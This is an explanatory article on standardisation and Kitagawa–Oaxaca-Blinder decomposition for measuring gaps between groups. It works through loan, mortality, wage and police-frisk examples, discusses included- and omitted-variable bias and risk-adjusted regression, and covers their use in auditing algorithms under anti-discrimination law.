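# Standardising over covariates to measure disparities between groups

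## What a gap between two groups combines

Standardisation is a statistical method for comparing the average outcomes of two groups whose members also differ in other ways. One town may have a higher death rate than another partly because more old people live there. A lender may approve one ethnic group more often than another partly because the two groups have different amounts of debt. Standardisation splits such a gap into the part that comes from these differing characteristics and the part that remains between people who share them. Demographers developed it in the nineteenth century to compare death rates, economists developed a regression version in the 1970s while studying wages, and auditors now apply both methods to the decisions and errors of algorithms and AI models.

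The *outcome* is the quantity compared between the groups, such as a wage, a decision, or a model's score or error. A *covariate* is an observed characteristic, other than group membership, that may be related to the outcome. A group's *covariate mix* is the distribution of the covariates among its members. A *conditional outcome* is the average outcome among members of a group who share the same covariate values. The *crude gap* is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes before any adjustment.

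### A loan example

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups, A and B, and records one covariate: whether the applicant's debt is low or high.

| | Low debt | High debt | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, share of applicants | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Group A, approval rate | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Group B, share of applicants | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Group B, approval rate | 80% | 45% | 59% |

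The last column follows from the other two. For A, 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82; for B, 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 45 = 59. The crude gap is 23 percentage points. In general, if p(x) is the share of a group's members with covariate value x, and m(x) is their conditional outcome, then

average outcome = Σ p(x) · m(x),

where the sum runs over all the covariate values. This is simple bookkeeping and holds for any group and any outcome. Demographers write the crude death rate in the same form, as the sum over age groups of the share of people in the group times its death rate; the course notes *Age-specific rates and probabilities* derive it in three lines.

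Two groups' averages can therefore differ because the shares differ, because the conditional outcomes differ, or both. Here both differ, since a larger share of B's applicants have high debt and the lender approves B less often at each level of debt.

To separate the two, we apply B's approval rates to A's covariate mix. This gives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 45 = 73, the approval rate B would have if it had A's debts but kept its own approval rate at each debt level. A's actual rate of 82 is 9 points higher. Since both figures use A's mix, those 9 points come only from different approval rates at each debt level, and they are the *unexplained part* of the gap. The remaining 14 points, between 73 and B's actual rate of 59, come only from different debts and are the *explained part*. Averaging both groups' conditional outcomes over one common mix is called *standardisation*, and the common mix, here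 A's, is the *reference mix*.

B's mix would serve as well. A's approval rates applied to B's debts give 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66. The unexplained part is then 66 − 59 = 7 points and the explained part 82 − 66 = 16. In symbols, with subscripts for the groups, the two splits are

gap = Σ p<sub>A</sub>(x) · [m<sub>A</sub>(x) − m<sub>B</sub>(x)] + Σ [p<sub>A</sub>(x) − p<sub>B</sub>(x)] · m<sub>B</sub>(x)

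gap = Σ p<sub>B</sub>(x) · [m<sub>A</sub>(x) − m<sub>B</sub>(x)] + Σ [p<sub>A</sub>(x) − p<sub>B</sub>(x)] · m<sub>A</sub>(x)

with the unexplained part first on each line. Both are exact. They disagree because A's advantage is 10 points among low-debt applicants and only 5 among high-debt ones, so a mix with more low-debt people in it gives a larger average advantage.

The explained part of a gap is not necessarily justified. The 14 points measure how much B's heavier debts add to the gap at this lender, but not whether the lender should weigh debt as it does or why B has more of it. The unexplained part is not by itself a measure of discrimination, because it includes the effects of whatever the covariates miss, such as income in this example. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, defines its unexplained component as differences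 in how characteristics relate to mental health plus the contribution of unobserved factors.

### What to do with the overlap between the two parts

The disagreement between 9 and 7, or between 14 and 16, is the same 2 points each time. A three-part version of the identity isolates them:

gap = Σ [p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>] · m<sub>B</sub> + Σ p<sub>B</sub> · [m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub>] + Σ [p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>] · [m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub>]

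For the loans, this gives 14 points for the mix, 7 for the approval rates, and 2 for their interaction. The interaction is positive (0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 2) because A's share of applicants in the low-debt category is 40 points higher than B's, and A's approval advantage is also larger in that category. These 2 points would disappear if the two groups had either the same mix of debts or the same approval rates, so they can't be assigned to either part alone. The sign of the interaction depends on which group's figures we start from. If we start from A's instead of B's, the mix accounts for 16 points, the approval rates for 9, and the interaction for −2.

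Evelyn Kitagawa's *Components of a Difference between Two Rates* (1955) was the first formal treatment of the decomposition. It gave both a three-part version and one that splits the interaction equally between the other two parts. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, describe the second version as treating the two populations symmetrically, with the mean of their two mixes as the standard. For the loans, that mean is 60% low-debt and 40% high-debt. With this mix, A's approval rate is 74% and B's is 66%, so the unexplained part is 8 points. The explained part uses the average of the two groups' approval rates, which is 85% for low debt and 47.5% for high debt, and comes to 0.4 × 85 − 0.4 × 47.5 = 15 points.

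| Version | From the mix | From the approval rates | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over A's mix | 14 | 9 | – |
| Over B's mix | 16 | 7 | – |
| Three parts, starting from B | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Kitagawa's average | 15 | 8 | – |

Published results often use the averaged version because demographers adopted it. Das Gupta's manual for the U.S. Census Bureau, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993), extended the approach to any number of covariates and populations. In its summary of the manual, the Bureau defends leaving out interactions because this makes the results simpler to interpret. That is a fair reason for a convention, but it isn't evidence that half of the 2 points came from debt.

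Real data can be far less tidy than the loan example. *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta's method* (Li, 2017) compares American women who have one child with those who have four or more. Of the mothers with one child, 72.1% wanted more children, compared with 11.5% of the mothers with four or more, a gap of 60.6 percentage points. But 47% of the one-child mothers were aged 20 to 24, compared with only 3% of the others, and in both groups young mothers wanted more children far more often than older ones. The averaged formula assigns 23.1 points of the gap to the groups' different age distributions and 37.5 to differences between women of the same age.

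The two parts can also have opposite signs. American women's crude death rate was only 1.4 per 1,000 higher in 1933 than in 2019, a surprisingly small difference given that 1933 was during the Great Depression. *Age-specific rates and probabilities* shows that death rates were higher in 1933 at nearly every age, by as much as ten times, but the 2019 population was much older. The age mix therefore contributes negatively to the gap, while the age-specific death rates contribute more than the whole gap. In such a case, reporting only "the percentage explained" gives a negative number or one above 100.

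### From death rates to wages

The method began with a dispute about how to compare the health of English districts. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London that they be compared by average age at death. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected within weeks that no two districts had the same distribution of ages. According to Keiding and Clayton, Neison apparently worked out the remedy over Christmas, which was to calculate what each district's average would have been with the age distribution of the metropolis. By 1883 the Registrar-General's report routinely gave standardised death rates, with the 1881 census of England and Wales as the reference population.

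In 1882, the Danish economist Harald Westergaard showed that leaving out a covariate other than age could reverse a comparison. Among the Danish doctors he studied, 341 died between 1815 and 1870. He expected 301 deaths based on national death rates for men of their ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors lived disproportionately in towns, where death rates were higher. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392. That was more than the number who had died, so medicine now looked like a healthy profession.

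These early calculations mostly compared standardised rates with one another. Social scientists later split the crude gap into parts. Li counts Wolfbein and Jaffe (1946) as forerunners, and in 1949 R. H. Turner, who like Kitagawa had a PhD from Chicago, related the gap in labour force participation between white and nonwhite Americans to marital status, position in the household and age. Kitagawa's first application compared how often people changed jobs in two cities, with migrant status and time in the labour force as covariates. She asked how much of the difference between the two rates was attributable to differences in the composition of the two populations, which did not require a theory of why people change jobs.

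Kitagawa also warned in 1955 that adding variables does not necessarily "explain" more of a difference between crude rates, as it does with the total variance in a regression (quoted in Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023, *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*). A covariate can predict the outcome very well and still explain none of the gap. If groups A and B had the same debts, the explained part would be zero, even though debt would still greatly affect each applicant's chances. Adding a covariate can also enlarge the unexplained part or reverse its sign, as place of residence did for the Danish doctors.

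The labour economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published their versions in 1973, without knowing of Kitagawa's work. Oaxaca wanted to estimate how much discrimination women faced on average in the American labour market. Blinder's *Wage Discrimination* compared the wages of white and black men, and of white men and white women. Both economists started from a causal and moral question rather than a descriptive one like Kitagawa's.

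Oaxaca set out the reasoning again in a later chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Let G be the proportion by which men's earnings exceed women's, and D the proportion due to discrimination. Then

ln(G + 1) = ln(D + 1) + ln(men's productivity / women's productivity).

If men and women were perfect substitutes for each other at work, the last term would be zero and the whole gap would be discrimination. The identity is sound, but the data don't include productivity, so the economist must assume that schooling, experience and similar variables are good enough proxies for it. The unexplained part of the wage gap equals discrimination only under that assumption.

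### How the regression version generalises the version for rates

Wages depend on characteristics that take many values, such as years of experience, so Oaxaca and Blinder could not simply sort workers into cells, as one can with low and high debt. They fitted a separate wage equation for each group using ordinary least squares, the standard method. With this method, a group's average wage equals a constant plus the sum of its average characteristics, each multiplied by its coefficient. This has the same form as share times conditional outcome, so the gap can be split in the same way. The explained part is the sum of the differences in average characteristics, each multiplied by one group's coefficient. Differences in coefficients and constants make up the rest.

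Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods coincide when the outcome is yes-or-no, every covariate is a set of mutually exclusive categories, and the regression is linear and fitted by ordinary least squares. The loan example meets all three conditions. Regressing approval on a marker for low debt and a marker for high debt, separately for each group and with no constant, gives coefficients equal to the approval rates, which are 90 and 50 for A and 80 and 45 for B. The average of each marker is the share of the group with that level of debt. Using the mean of the two groups' coefficients then reproduces Kitagawa's 15 and 8. "All Kitagawa decompositions are OB, but not all OB are Kitagawa decompositions," they conclude, where OB stands for Oaxaca-Blinder. The condition on the outcome reflects Kitagawa's interest in rates, but the arithmetic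 works just as well with the average wage in each cell.

The term *reference group* causes a good deal of confusion. In the Oaxaca-Blinder literature, it means the group whose conditional outcomes are used to weight the difference in covariates. The explained part of the loan gap is 14 points when B's approval rates are used, which makes B the reference group. The unexplained part, 9 points, is then an average over A's mix. Someone who reads "reference group B" as "standardised to B's mix" will expect the unexplained part to be 7 points.

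The older version still has the practical advantage of needing only the shares and the rates, not individual records, so a lender or a hospital can let outsiders check its figures without identifying anyone. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that a regression can do the same from published sample moments, the averages and covariances from which least squares calculates its coefficients. They have reservations about the now common label "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition", which they found in 717 works on Google Scholar in September 2024, because it suggests that Kitagawa's formula can handle data it was not designed for. Oaxaca has an obvious interest in the matter, but the algebra is right, and the warning is useful to anyone putting a continuous covariate into a formula made for categories.

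### Three outcomes an audit may compare

These formulas apply whatever the outcome is. This can lead to errors in an audit of an algorithm or AI model, because three quite different quantities can be used as the outcome.

One kind of outcome is what happened to people, such as whether a borrower repaid, whether a patient fell ill, or what a worker earned. The method was first used on outcomes of this kind, namely deaths and wages. A gap in repayment between A and B reflects the borrowers' circumstances and perhaps the terms of their loans, but it is not by itself a finding about the lender's model.

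An audit may instead compare what a system decided or predicted, such as an approval, a price or a risk score. The 23-point gap in the loan example is a gap in decisions. The lender has a record of its decision for every applicant, including those it refused, and can change these decisions by changing its rule.

Another outcome is how often the system was wrong. An error is a mismatch between the system's decision or prediction and what happened, so an auditor needs a record of both. For example, measuring the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong requires comparing its output with a correct transcript of what the speaker said.

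Auditing decisions and auditing errors can give different results for the same applicants. Suppose the lender switches to approving everyone with low debt and nobody with high debt. The two groups then have the same approval rate at each debt level, so the unexplained part of the gap in decisions is zero over any reference mix. Suppose also that 60% of A's high-debt applicants would have repaid a loan, and 70% of B's. Among high-debt applicants, the rule then wrongly refuses 60% of A and 70% of B, a 10-point gap in errors between people with the same recorded debt. An audit of decisions alone would miss this gap, and an audit of errors would find it only if the auditor could learn whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The lender's files cannot show that, because it never lent them the money.

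## Choosing the covariates to adjust for

An adjusted gap compares people who are alike in the covariates the analyst chose, so gaps adjusted for different covariates measure different things, even when all are calculated correctly. The loan example compared applicants with the same debt. If the lender also recorded income, the gap between applicants with the same debt and income might be smaller. Adjusting for neighbourhood as well might shrink it further, perhaps only because A and B live in different places and the lender favours the places where A lives.

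The choice of covariates can also decide whether a system passes a test. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, describe a test from US employment discrimination law that people now use for algorithms. They point out that, despite its name, the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule. A system fails if the disadvantaged group's selection rate is less than 80% of the advantaged group's. In the loan example, B's approval rate is 59% and A's is 82%, a ratio of 72%, so the lender fails. If B had A's debts, its approval rate would be 73% and the ratio 89%, so the lender would pass. These calculations can't settle whether to adjust for debt.

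### Adjusting for too little and for too much

*Omitted-variable bias* is the error from leaving out a relevant factor that differs between the groups. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a loan officer who considers payment history. If payment history differs by race but is missing from the data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. Westergaard's first calculation for the Danish doctors had this bias because it left out where they lived. The gaps in mortgage studies also depend on whether the researchers have credit scores. Jung and colleagues consider this bias "the rule rather than the exception", because researchers can rarely measure everything relevant to a decision.

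Adjusting for every covariate in the data, known as "kitchen sink" regression, risks hiding part of the disparity. This happens when the analysis adjusts for a factor that does not justify the difference between groups, an error that the legal scholar Ian Ayres named *included-variable bias*. An extreme example would be adjusting for the pitch of applicants' voices when testing for a gender gap in hiring. Similarly, an analysis of redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, would find no racial discrimination if it adjusted for neighbourhood, because lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

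Ayres made the argument using *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. From 1955 the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out most Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little relation to job performance and held the rule unlawful whatever the company's motive. Ayres observed that a regression of the company's decisions could easily have controlled for the diploma, and that this would probably have reduced the estimated racial gap. But the smaller gap would not have been a defence, because the complaint was about the effect of the diploma rule itself.

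A small model in Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues' *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* shows the mechanism. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and among them the chance of promotion rises with experience, from 0 for the newest employee to 1 for the longest-serving. Experience has the same distribution in both groups and is unrelated to diplomas, so the average chance for a diploma holder is 50%. Suppose that 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma:

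| | White employees | Black employees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a diploma | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Promotion rate with a diploma | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Promotion rate without a diploma | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Promotion rate, all employees | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

An analyst who adjusts for experience and diplomas finds an unexplained part of zero, while one who adjusts for experience alone finds 20 points. In general, if half the employees belong to each group and half have diplomas, the second figure is half the size of the correlation between race and having a diploma, which is 0.4 here. The first analyst's regression describes the company's decisions perfectly, and more data would only make the zero more precise. It correctly shows that the company treated Black and White diploma holders alike, but the Court was asking whether the company had a good reason to require the diploma.

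US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which concerns a discriminatory purpose, from *disparate impact*, which concerns practices whose adverse effects on a protected group lack justification, even without such a purpose. The distinction matters for algorithms. A model gives the same output to any two people with the same inputs. So if it doesn't use race as an input and an auditor adjusts fully for every input it does use, the unexplained part of the disparity must be zero, even if half of the inputs are stand-ins for race.

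Many covariates are hard to class as either relevant or stand-ins for group membership. Postcodes track race where housing is segregated, but may also carry information a lender can legitimately use. Even in *Griggs*, a diploma probably predicted job performance slightly. Ayres suggested keeping such covariates but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues object that a specific cap is hard to determine and defend.

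Experimenters also have to choose which attributes to hold fixed. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, discusses a study in which Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were similar in age and education, wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and followed a script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than to White men. The researchers did not try to equalise accents. The chapter defends this because accent is part of how people understand race, and adds that holding many attributes fixed arguably gives a lower bound on discrimination. That argument applies to records of real decisions only if the analyst has omitted no important variables, because omitting them can bias the estimate up as well as down.

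The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs no covariates. If a lender holds minority applicants to a higher standard, those it approves should repay more often than other approved applicants. However, the test can wrongly indicate discrimination when the lender applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either 99% or 50%, and the lender approves everyone above 90%. Approved Black borrowers then repay more often, so the test wrongly indicates that they faced a higher standard. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. It arises because an average repayment rate depends on everyone above the threshold, not just the people near it.

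### Comparing people at equal risk

In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose *risk-adjusted regression*, a three-step method that uses each covariate only to the extent that it predicts something the decision-maker may legitimately care about.

**Estimate risk.** The analyst uses all the available information, including possible stand-ins for race, to predict the quantity that would justify the decision. For a loan this might be the expected profit, for a job the applicant's productivity, and for a police search the chance of finding a weapon. In the last case,

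R = Pr(weapon | information available before the search).

**Compare decisions at equal risk.** The analyst then drops all the separate covariates and keeps only R:

adjusted gap = average over R of [Pr(search | group j, R) − Pr(search | comparison group, R)].

This method standardises over a single covariate, risk, using the distribution of risk in the whole population as the reference mix. In practice, Jung and colleagues approximate it with a linear regression of the decision on group and risk, and take the difference between the two groups' coefficients. Applied to *Griggs*, the method would give weight to a diploma only to the extent that it predicted job performance.

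The estimates of R will contain errors. To test how sensitive the adjusted gap is to them, the analyst assumes an average difference between the estimates and the true risks, then calculates the smallest and largest adjusted gaps compatible with it. The true risks must also fit the observed data, such as how often searches of each group found a weapon.

Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York City Police Department between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped, meaning pat down their outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. Because the legal purpose of a frisk is to keep the officer safe, the chance of finding a weapon is an unusually clear measure of risk. Only 1.7% of frisks found one. Officers recorded each stop on a standard form, including the time and place, the suspected crime, and reasons such as a "suspicious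 bulge" or "furtive movements".

The researchers fitted the risk model to the frisks among roughly one million stops from 2008 and 2009. They then used it to estimate the risk for each of the 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011, including stops without a frisk. The 2019 version of the study used the same data with a more flexible risk model and reported odds instead of percentage points.

| Comparison with White pedestrians | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians (2026) | Odds of a frisk relative to White pedestrians (2019) |
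|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 13 to 14 points | about 1.7 |
| All recorded covariates | 3 to 4 points | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | about 15 points | about 2 |

Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Adjusting for the risk of carrying a weapon makes the gap larger because that risk was highest for White pedestrians, at an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. In the previous section's terms, the explained part of the gap is slightly negative.

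The ordinary regression gives a much smaller gap because it adjusts for anything that predicts a frisk, whether or not it predicts a weapon. For example, officers recorded "furtive movements" more often for some races than others and treated them as grounds for a frisk, but these movements predicted poorly who had a weapon. Adjusting for them leaves the disparity from these frisks out of the estimated gap, much as adjusting for the diploma would leave out the disparity it caused in an analysis of Duke Power.

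A simulation in the 2019 version supports this reading. Jung and colleagues created artificial stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but not directly on race, so there was no disparate treatment. But the frisks were poorly matched to risk. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for White ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The ordinary regression showed almost no gap, while the risk-adjusted one closely recovered both figures. The simulation shows that the two methods measure different things, but it can't show that the risk estimates for the real stops were right, because the simulated frisks depended only on recorded information.

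Outside policing, *Estimated Childhood Lead Exposure From Drinking Water in Chicago* uses the method to test for racial gaps in which census blocks had their water screened for lead. The covariates are each block's racial make-up and its risk of lead exposure, predicted by a machine learning model. An adjusted gap would mean that the city screened some groups' water less often than their risk warranted.

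### Where the risk estimates can fail

The New York records show whether someone had a weapon only if an officer frisked them. To estimate risk for everyone else, Jung and colleagues had to assume that people with the same recorded circumstances were equally likely to have a weapon whether or not they were frisked. This assumption is doubtful because an officer may frisk a pedestrian for giving a nervous answer, which the form may not mention. The people officers frisked would then be more likely to have a weapon than unfrisked people with the same recorded circumstances, and a model fitted to the frisked group would overstate the risk of the others.

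To gauge how much such errors could matter, Jung and colleagues removed 20 recorded circumstances from the data, including "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer", and estimated the risks again. On average the estimates moved by 0.7 percentage points, or 44% of the overall rate at which frisks found weapons. Large gaps remained for both groups even when the researchers allowed for errors of 50% of that rate. The gaps also remained in a different test in the 2019 version, which assumed that an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

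This is fairly strong evidence, mainly because the unadjusted gap was already 13 to 14 points and adjusting for risk barely changed it. To explain the gap, Black and Hispanic pedestrians would have to be substantially riskier than White pedestrians in ways the forms missed, but the recorded evidence suggests the opposite. Still, the 0.7-point benchmark measures only how much the information officers recorded mattered, and nobody knows whether what they left out mattered less. The evidence is also weaker in the precincts where at least 97% of the people stopped were not White, because an error of 0.7 points there could reverse the sign of the gap or hide a gap about ten times as large as the estimate.

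The data begin with the stop, so the method can't measure discrimination in whom the police stop. The lower estimated risk of the Black and Hispanic pedestrians suggests that officers stopped them on less evidence, although Jung and colleagues call this only weak evidence of bias, partly because of infra-marginality. A study of frisks among people whom the police stopped could find no gap even if there were a large disparity in whom they stopped. Similarly, an audit of a lender that starts from completed applications could miss a disparity in whom the lender discouraged from applying.

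A more serious problem is that the outcome that defines risk may itself be biased. Jung and colleagues chose frisks partly because a weapon is either there or not. Hiring is harder, because supervisors' ratings may stand in for productivity. Suppose supervisors underrate group B, and the employer hires everyone whose predicted rating exceeds a threshold. An auditor who estimates risk from the same ratings will find that applicants with equal predicted ratings get equal decisions, so the adjusted gap will be zero however biased the ratings are. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm for allocating health resources, whose use of health costs could put Black patients at a disadvantage. An auditor who compared patients at equal predicted cost would have built that disadvantage into the comparison. The sensitivity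 analysis doesn't help much, because it assumes that the recorded outcomes of the people searched, hired or treated are correct.

Considerations other than risk may also be legitimate. A weapon near a school may matter more than one elsewhere, and police commanders may want more frisks in high-crime areas as a deterrent. When Jung and colleagues also adjusted for precinct and type of location in the 2019 version, Hispanic pedestrians' odds of being frisked fell from 1.9 to 1.6 times those of White pedestrians, while Black pedestrians' odds stayed at about 2.0 times. They warn that each such addition can reintroduce included-variable bias, so it needs a clearly stated reason.

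The analyst must also decide whether to use race itself to estimate risk. Leaving out a protected characteristic can distort the estimates. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without gender overstates women's risk. But the law may forbid the decision-maker from using the characteristic, and it's then debatable whether the benchmark should use it. For the New York stops, the risk estimates were nearly the same with or without race.

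### Explainable discrimination and conditional demographic disparity

Many early methods for making machine learning fair tried to remove the whole crude gap from a model's decisions. Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders argued in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013) that this can produce reverse discrimination. In the loan example, if the lender approved B at A's rate for each level of debt, B's overall approval rate would be 66%, still below A's 82%. To close the remaining gap without changing A's approvals, the lender would have to approve B's applicants more often than A's applicants with the same debt.

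They therefore divided the gap in two. The analyst names an *explanatory attribute*, such as debt, and calculates the *explainable* part of the gap. They call the rest *illegal* discrimination. The formula is the same as Kitagawa's average, so for the loans it again gives 15 points for the explainable part and 8 for the illegal part. What is new is that their methods use the split as a target, changing a model's training data to remove only the illegal part. However, the label "illegal" is too strong, because the 8 points also include the effect of every omitted covariate.

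Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell applied the idea to European law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that European courts judge discrimination case by case, without fixed statistical thresholds, and concluded that no formula could replace the judge. They proposed *conditional demographic disparity* as a standard statistic for courts to start from. Within each category of a legitimate factor, it shows a disparity if a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people approved.

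Suppose that A and B have 1,000 loan applicants each. Among applicants with low debt, B makes up 50% of the refusals and 31% of the approvals. Among those with high debt, it makes up 77% of the refusals and 73% of the approvals. B is at a disadvantage in both categories, as the approval rates also showed. But the difference between B's share of refusals and its share of approvals depends on the sizes of the two groups. If B had only 100 applicants and the approval rates stayed the same, its shares in the low-debt category would be 9% and 4%, and the difference would shrink from 19 points to 5. An auditor comparing lenders, or tracking one lender as its customers change, should therefore report the approval rates too.

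Neither proposal specifies which factors to adjust for. Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, note that several studies of tools for predicting reoffending compare people with the same number of prior convictions. This comparison is reasonable if convictions reflect only past conduct, but less so if they also reflect where the police looked for crime, because the covariate is then shaped by earlier discrimination.

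### Who decides which factors are legitimate

Statistics can show what a factor predicts, but whether an employer or lender may rely on it is a legal and moral question. US disparate-impact law divides the work of answering it. Jung and colleagues' supporting information describes three steps that developed over half a century of cases:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
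2. The defendant shows that a legitimate goal substantially justifies the practice.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a feasible alternative would do less harm.

Covariates matter most at the second step. An employer that wants a court to compare only people with diplomas must show why a diploma matters for the job, and the court decides whether the employer has shown this. Risk-adjusted regression provides evidence only on this step, so it can't show whether a better practice was available.

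Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that algorithms suit this procedure well. An algorithm's outputs are reproducible, so a plaintiff can test the stated justification and any alternatives, whereas nobody can rerun a human manager's decisions from last year without the diploma rule. The statutes also require plaintiffs to specify a particular practice, and an algorithm is easy to identify as one. The argument is strongest for conventional scoring models, because a language model may give different answers to the same application, and a tester would then have to repeat each trial many times. With either kind of model, the plaintiff needs access to the system.

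Disparate-impact claims rest on particular statutes, not on the US Constitution. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, and some states, including Illinois and California, go further. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows (Executive Order 14281), and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal funds. But an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, and Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still bring employment claims without the government's support. *When Machines Discriminate*, a report by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that campaigns for the doctrine, describes the order as based on a fundamental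 misunderstanding of the law.

EU law uses the term *indirect discrimination*. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Separate directives apply similar tests to sex, and to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof passes to the other side. National courts apply the test, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets it.

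In both systems the decision-maker has to justify using a contested factor, and a judge decides whether the justification succeeds. An auditor who adjusts for that factor without saying so has already accepted the justification. It is safer to report the gap with and without the adjustment, and to give the reason for each version.

### How well the covariate is measured

Adjusting for even a legitimate covariate can mislead if it is measured badly. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the radiologists' scale may miss some of the damage.

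Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained a neural network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They then measured the racial gap in pain among 1,295 other people. Adjusting for severity using the radiologists' standard grade accounted for 9% of the gap, and using the network's prediction accounted for 43%.

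Both analyses used the same patients, outcome and concept of severity, and differed only in how they measured severity. An analyst with only the radiologists' grades would have left 91% of the gap unexplained and might have looked for its causes outside the knee. Even with the better measure, more than half of the gap remained. The network may also have partly learned to recognise race from the images, which would make its prediction a stand-in for the group and introduce included-variable bias. An analyst can check whether the prediction tracks pain among Black patients and White patients separately, since a marker of race could not do that.

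Sometimes the auditor knows people's groups but has no direct measurement of the covariate. Prost and colleagues give the example of a model that flags toxic online comments. An auditor wants to compare comments on the same topic about different demographic groups, but one set of comments is labelled only by group and another only by topic. A common workaround is to train a classifier on the second set and use it to guess the topics in the first.

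The resulting error depends on the classifier's *precision* (the share of the comments it assigns to a topic that belong there) and its *recall* (the share of the comments on the topic that it finds). Prost and colleagues prove that if both are at least 1 − γ in each group, the measured gap differs from the true one by at most 2γ. With precision and recall of 90%, the error could therefore be as large as 20 percentage points, which is much larger than most of the gaps in this section. This bound is a worst case, and the errors can partly cancel if the classifier performs about equally well in both groups.

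In the loan example, the lender approves 90% of A and 80% of B among applicants with low debt, a gap of 10 points. Suppose that, in each group, a tenth of the applicants the auditor's records list as low-debt really have high debt, and that the lender knows the true debts. The approval rates among applicants listed as low-debt are then 86% for A and 76.5% for B, and the gap of 9.5 points is nearly right. Suppose instead that the records are perfect for A but wrong for a fifth of the B applicants listed as low-debt. A's rate is 90%, B's falls to 73%, and the gap rises to 17 points. If the groups are equally large in this category, the average error rate is the same in both cases, so an overall accuracy figure would not reveal the problem.

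Prost and colleagues contrast guessing the covariate with guessing the group itself, for example from surnames. Errors in the group label put people on the wrong side of the comparison, which makes the sources of error much harder to separate. Earlier studies that guessed the group could guarantee small errors only under strong independence assumptions. An auditor who has to guess either the covariate or the group can therefore say more about the likely error by guessing the covariate, if they have a sample with both labels to check precision and recall in each group.

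## Calculating the adjusted gap by cells, regression or weights

To split a gap, an analyst needs one figure that the records don't contain, which is the average outcome B would have with A's covariate mix and its own conditional outcomes. In the loan example, this was an approval rate of 73%. In symbols, the missing figure is

S = Σ p<sub>A</sub>(x) · m<sub>B</sub>(x).

S is group B's average outcome, standardised to group A's covariate mix. A's average minus S is the unexplained part of the gap, and S minus B's average is the explained part. The analyst can estimate S from cell averages, from a regression, or by reweighting B's members to match A's mix. Swapping A and B in these definitions makes B's mix the reference.

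### Averaging the cells

1. Sort the members of both groups into cells, one for each combination of covariate values.
2. In each cell, calculate each group's average outcome, m<sub>A</sub>(x) and m<sub>B</sub>(x).
3. Calculate each cell's share of the reference mix, q(x).
4. Multiply the gap in each cell by that share and add the results:

adjusted gap = Σ q(x) · [m<sub>A</sub>(x) − m<sub>B</sub>(x)].

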